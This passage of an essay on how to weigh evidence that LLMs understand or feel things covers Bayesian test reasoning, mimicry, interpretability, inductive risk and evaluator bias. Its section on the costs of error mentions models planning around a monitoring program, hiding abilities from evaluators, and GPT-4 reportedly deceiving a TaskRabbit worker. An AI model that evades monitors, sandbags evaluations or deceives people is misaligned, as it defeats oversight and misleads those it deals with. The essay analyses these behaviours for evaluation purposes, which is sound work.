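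A historical case shows what happens when an initial doubt never comes to matter less, whatever the evidence. In 1772 Boston printers refused to publish Phillis Wheatley, a young enslaved African poet, because they did not believe she had written her poems. Eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her and signed a statement that she had. They began from a prejudice, but her answers could change their minds. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet", and no poem could have persuaded him otherwise. Gilestro compares this case with arguments about LLMs only in the form of the reasoning, and says that the wrongs done to enslaved people have no parallel in those arguments.

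### The same result from a person and a model

A calculation shows how the same concept of understanding can require different amounts of evidence. An examiner gives a person and an LLM the same test on probability, and both pass. Before the test, she thought each was 50% likely to understand the subject. She expects any candidate who understands it to pass 90% of the time. A person who doesn't understand it would pass only 5% of the time, but an LLM that doesn't would pass 60% of the time, because developers trained it on many similar tests.

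By Bayes' rule, the probability that a candidate who passes understands the subject is

(chance of understanding and passing) / (total chance of passing).

For the person, this is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

For the LLM, it is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60.

The examiner then writes a new kind of problem, which an LLM without understanding would solve only 10% of the time. If the LLM solves it, she can start from 0.60 and calculate again:

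(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.93.

She is now almost as confident about the LLM as about the person. She used the same concept of understanding for both but needed more evidence for the LLM.

This assumes that the two tests are independent, in the sense that once we know whether an LLM understands probability, its result on one test doesn't help us predict its result on the other. But suppose the new problem resembles the old test more than the examiner realised, so that an LLM that passed the old test without understanding probability would solve the new problem 80% of the time. Solving it would then raise the probability that the LLM understands only from 0.60 to 0.63. More generally, passing ten tests is little better evidence of understanding than passing one if the same trick works on all of them.

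Examiners can reduce this risk by writing problems after the model's training has ended, or by searching the training data for similar ones. Gilestro describes a 2026 project in which a mathematics agent worked on 700 open conjectures from a database of Paul Erdős's problems and found new solutions to five. The researchers also searched its reasoning for signs of unwitting plagiarism. Unlike these checks, dismissing every success because the model learned from human text sets a standard that mathematicians would also fail, since they learn from other people's proofs.

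The examiner could also account for how the LLM was made by giving it a lower starting probability, as Gilestro would. If she started at 0.10, the old test would raise the probability to 0.14, the new problem would then raise it to 0.60, and another independent problem of the same quality would raise it to 0.93. A sceptical examiner would therefore need more evidence but could still be convinced, unless her starting probability was zero, as Jefferson's seems to have been.

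### Treating a pass as no evidence

The old test is also less informative about the LLM when the LLM fails.

| Candidate | Before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| LLM | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A failure changes the examiner's opinion of the LLM three times as much as a pass does. This isn't bias, because before the test she gives the LLM a 75% chance of passing (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6), so a failure is more surprising. Weighted by their probabilities, the smaller gain from a pass and the larger loss from a failure balance (0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50).

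The possible changes in probability would not balance if a failure lowered it and a pass left it unchanged. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, points out that for someone who reasoned this way, a test could lower their estimate but never raise it. They should therefore lower their estimate before giving the test.

Rushing attributes a more careful rule to critics of LLMs such as Bender and Koller. On this rule, behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability in an AI system unless we have a theoretical reason to think it relevant. The reason might be that the system's symbols are *grounded*, meaning suitably connected to the things they stand for. The rule is meant to protect us from the ELIZA effect, but it has a strange consequence. Suppose that someone who follows it starts out 50% confident that a system understands language, and would revise that figure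 as follows after learning both the test result and whether the symbols are grounded:

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols grounded | 90% | 60% |
| Symbols not grounded | 40% | 20% |

Under the rule, the test result alone must leave their confidence at 50%. After a pass, they must put the chance that the symbols are grounded at 20%, since 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50. After a fail, they must put it at 75%, since 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50. So they must think a system is much more likely to have grounded symbols if it fails the test than if it passes.

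Rushing shows that this follows for any numbers that fit the rule. We would have to become more confident that a dustbin has grounded symbols when it ignores our questions, and less confident that a student has them when the student answers. Defenders could instead say that behaviour is weak evidence rather than worthless, but Rushing thinks they would then have to accept either the same absurdity or the view that sophisticated behaviour is very common. The second view is quite reasonable for LLMs, because training on human text makes sophisticated answers common whether or not a model understands them. The figure of 60% reflects this, but it should vary from test to test and will be low for some.

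### The gaming problem

For some capacities, a system that lacks the capacity may be likely to pass every test that anyone can think of. In an article carried by YFile (2023), a news site of York University in Canada, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discuss *sentience*, the capacity for feelings. They call it *gaming* when a system without feelings uses human-generated training data to mimic behaviour likely to persuade people that it has them. The system need not intend to deceive anyone. Andrews and Birch conclude that when gaming occurs, the behaviour is no longer evidence of sentience.

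Suppose an LLM with feelings would say "I am lonely" 90% of the time in some situation, and one without feelings would say it just as often. If the examiner started with a probability of 0.50 that the LLM has feelings, hearing it say this should not change that probability. Asking a new kind of question helped when the subject was probability, but it would not help here, because a system that isn't lonely could give any reply about loneliness that a lonely one could.

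Schwitzgebel develops a more general version in *AI and Consciousness*, using the viceroy butterfly, which has wings like those of the toxic monarch. Once we know that the viceroy mimics the monarch, we need evidence other than its wings to tell whether it is toxic too. When biologists fed viceroys without their wings to birds in 1991, the birds found them about as unpalatable as monarchs. Mimicry therefore removes a reason for believing something without giving us a reason to believe the opposite. Schwitzgebel thinks that Searle's Chinese room and Bender and Koller's octopus similarly undermine the inference from fluent text to conscious understanding, without showing that understanding is absent.

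Some AI systems are not mimics. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, learned mainly by playing against itself, and its training rewarded it for winning, not for looking like a Go player. Its victories are therefore excellent evidence that it is good at Go. LLMs are partly mimics, because developers first train them to reproduce human text and then often reward them for correct answers. *AI and Consciousness* concludes that the argument applies less straightforwardly to such models, but that doubts about their consciousness are still justified because their humanlike style comes mainly from human text. The source of that style seems a good reason to doubt a model's report that it is lonely, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt the model's ability to program when its training rewarded it for writing programs that worked.

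The gaming problem also affects denials. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the same model can play a character who claims to be conscious or one who denies it, so neither statement is much evidence about the model. They mention a proposal to train models on questions about themselves whose answers researchers can check, in the hope that their other self-reports would become more reliable.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares what models say about their own behaviour with what they do. On its measure of predictive success, a model's own answers scored 0.24 at predicting its behaviour, while the average of other models' answers about themselves scored 0.35. Part of that difference may come from averaging, which tends to cancel out individual errors. There is stronger evidence in the finding that each model's answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models'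 behaviour. The models seem to have a fair idea of how AI systems behave but almost no special knowledge of themselves. Training a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its predictions of that behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour.

Looking inside a model avoids some of these difficulties. Researchers have found patterns of activity that correspond to emotions and have altered a model's output by changing them. Van Duijn and colleagues say that these patterns count as emotion-like states if an emotion is defined by its role in a system, but that it remains uncertain whether the model feels anything. A model may need some representation of sadness just to write about sad people.

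### Is only the human mind a black box?

Another argument for treating people and machines unequally is based on how much we know about each. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen, Belkin and colleagues treat people and LLMs as two black boxes and compare their outputs. We do not fully understand how the human mind produces intelligent behaviour, and we have no explanation of that behaviour without intelligence. LLMs, by contrast, are built on known principles, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci considers this mechanism enough to explain what they do without mentioning understanding.

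Whether a model's training objective is a sufficient explanation depends on what we want to explain. The objective explains why the model tends to produce likely text, but not how it gets a new sum right. The modular-addition network had the same objective when it relied on memorised answers as when it later used a general method. Someone who knew only the objective could not have said which method the network was using, and that difference matters when asking whether it could add.

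Bonard, in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, compares LLMs with ELIZA. Anyone who reads ELIZA's code can see its keyword trick. Nobody can do the same with an LLM, because its designers specify how it learns, not the steps it will follow to produce its answers. Vannacci accepts that those steps are hard to retrace, but treats this as a matter of complexity. Yet we would need to know the steps to tell whether the model is doing something like ELIZA's trick.

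Vannacci accepts that artificial general intelligence may be possible, but he says that establishing it would require evidence that a system's known generative mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour. If "mechanism" means the training objective, studies of networks that learned to add or to track an Othello board may already be such evidence. If it means everything that happens inside the system, no machine could qualify, however intelligent, because something inside it always produces its behaviour. Brains would also fail if neuroscientists finished explaining them. Vannacci could reply that humans are intelligent whatever neuroscientists discover, since we take the concept of intelligence from the human case. But then human behaviour is good evidence for a reason other than our ignorance of the brain, and the contrast between machines as open boxes and brains as closed ones does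 not support his standard.

Even full access to a model's internals might not settle the matter. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses attempts to find beliefs inside LLMs. Researchers train a probe to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether a sentence such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" is true. One early probe, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not", so it had not found a general representation of truth. Later researchers found representations that work for both kinds of sentence. But a successful probe might still be detecting something other than truth, such as whether experts widely believe the sentence.

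It is also hard to distinguish belief from *acceptance*, treating something as true for a practical purpose, with a probe. A barrister may accept that a client is innocent for the length of a trial without believing it. We can tell the difference by watching the barrister in other settings, such as when someone suggests hiring the client as a babysitter. Friedman and Duede therefore recommend both studying a model's internal activity and testing its behaviour in many contexts, with different evidence and stakes.

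### The costs of being wrong

Suppose the examiner has finished testing and is 60% confident that an LLM has some capacity. Whether she should treat it as having that capacity depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the model has the capacity, F the loss from a false attribution and M the loss from a missed one. For simplicity, assume that correct verdicts cause no loss.

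1. If she attributes the capacity, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F.
2. If she does not, she is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is pM.
3. Attributing it is cheaper when (1 − p)F < pM.
4. Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), so she should attribute the capacity when p > F/(F + M).

If a missed attribution is four times as bad as a false one, so that F = 1 and M = 4, the threshold is 0.2. If a false attribution is four times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 0.8.

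Assessing danger often resembles the first case. Suppose the capacity is making plans to get around a monitoring program, and the probabilities are the same as in the examiner's tests. An LLM that passed the old test has a 0.60 probability of having the capacity, well above the threshold of 0.2, so the company should protect the monitor. Even an LLM that failed would have a probability of 0.20, exactly on the threshold. Rushing also mentions the worry that a dangerous model might hide its abilities from evaluators, which would make a failure even less reassuring.

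Not every alarming story deserves belief, however. In a 2023 safety evaluation, GPT-4 got a worker from the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The evaluators reported that the model had deceived the worker on its own. According to Rushing, Melanie Mitchell objected that it had needed a great deal of prompting and help. Her objection is a good reason to think it less likely that GPT-4 could carry out such a deception unaided. But with a threshold of 0.2, even a fairly low probability can justify precautions or a better test. False alarms can also do damage, by delaying useful products and drawing attention away from harms that AI systems are already causing. If a false alarm were as bad as a missed danger, the threshold would rise to 0.5.

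Relying on advice is often more like the second case. An official who wrongly assumes that a model understands the rules on veterans' benefits may deny someone money they are owed, while an official who wrongly doubts it loses some time looking up the rules. With a threshold of 0.8, the official should not rely on a model at 0.60 but could rely on one at 0.93. If the official can check each answer in a minute, wrongly assuming that the model understands does much less harm, and 0.60 may be enough.

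Deciding which harms to count in F can be difficult. Some people fear that users will be hurt by wrongly believing that their chatbot is conscious. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a reply to Birch's essay, doubts that this belief is central to the problem. A user may have the illusion of talking to the same companion throughout a conversation without concluding that it is conscious, and the illusion could still be harmful. F should include only the harm that the false attribution causes.

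### Should costs affect belief?

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot manage this risk without making value judgements. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

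Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. This separation is useful to the examiner, who can give the same figure, 0.60, to the company protecting its monitor and to the official seeking advice, although they should act differently. Someone who hears a noise downstairs may lock the bedroom door without believing that there is a burglar. Similarly, for security purposes, the company can accept, without believing, that the model can plan.

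Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the probability is correct. In 2000 Heather Douglas added that scientists make risky choices long before they reach a conclusion. Her examples include pathologists who examined the same slides of rats' livers and disagreed about how many showed cancer. A pathologist who counts every doubtful slide as cancer will miss fewer tumours but raise more false alarms than one who counts none.

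People who test LLMs face similar choices, such as whether an odd answer is bad enough to count as "ridiculous" on Leyton-Brown and Shoham's standard. The examiner's 0.60 depends on many such choices, so Jeffrey's separation is never complete. But Douglas does not think that values may replace evidence, and the consequences of a mistake give no reason to believe that a model lacks a capacity. A company that would lose money if its model turned out to be dangerous should not think danger less likely for that reason. The best practice is to publish the probability with the rules for scoring doubtful answers, so that people for whom a mistake would have different consequences can see how much the probability depends on those rules.

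### Biases in the people who judge

In *The Cognitive Biases Behind Inflationary and Deflationary Claims about Large Language Models*, Palminteri and Pistilli argue that biases such as believing what suits us may create or strengthen both the boldest claims about LLMs and the dismissal of LLMs as mere tricksters.

They name three biases in particular:

- *Wishful thinking* is believing what one would like to be true. An investor in an AI company may want its model to be intelligent, and a translator may want it not to be.
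- *Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. A researcher who has said for years that neural networks could never reason may find it easier to redefine reasoning than to admit a mistake.
- *The illusion of depth of understanding* is the overconfidence that Rozenblit and Keil found when people rated their understanding of zips and helicopters. Someone who knows that an LLM predicts tokens may feel that nothing remains to be explained, while an enthusiast may be equally overconfident about what human thinking involves.

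(The investor, the translator and the other examples are only illustrations.) Palminteri and Pistilli recommend keeping a "skeptical open mind", treating LLMs' cognitive abilities as worth studying while being cautious about exaggerated claims. The advice is sensible, but a biased person can still be right, and a moderate opinion can also be biased, for example when someone chooses it because it is the safest thing to say in front of colleagues.

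Gilestro gives an example of how assessors' expectations may affect the way they describe a result. In a 2025 study, Loru and colleagues asked six LLMs and a group of non-experts to judge the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85–97% of the time, while the people did no better than chance. Yet the researchers described the models' success as an illusion of knowledge, based on associations between words, and said that the people had used different and less consistent indicators. They may be right about the models, whose training data probably included a great deal about those news sources. But showing that the models relied on such associations would require a further test, for example with invented sources that are reliable but written in an unreliable style, or the reverse.

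Assessors can guard against such effects by giving people and models matched conditions, as Millière and Rathkopf recommend, and by grading answers without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. Blind grading is consistent with Maudlin's point that origins are relevant, because the examiner already takes the LLM's training into account when she estimates that a model without understanding would pass 60% of the time. If she also marks its answers more harshly because a machine wrote them, she counts the same reason for doubt twice.
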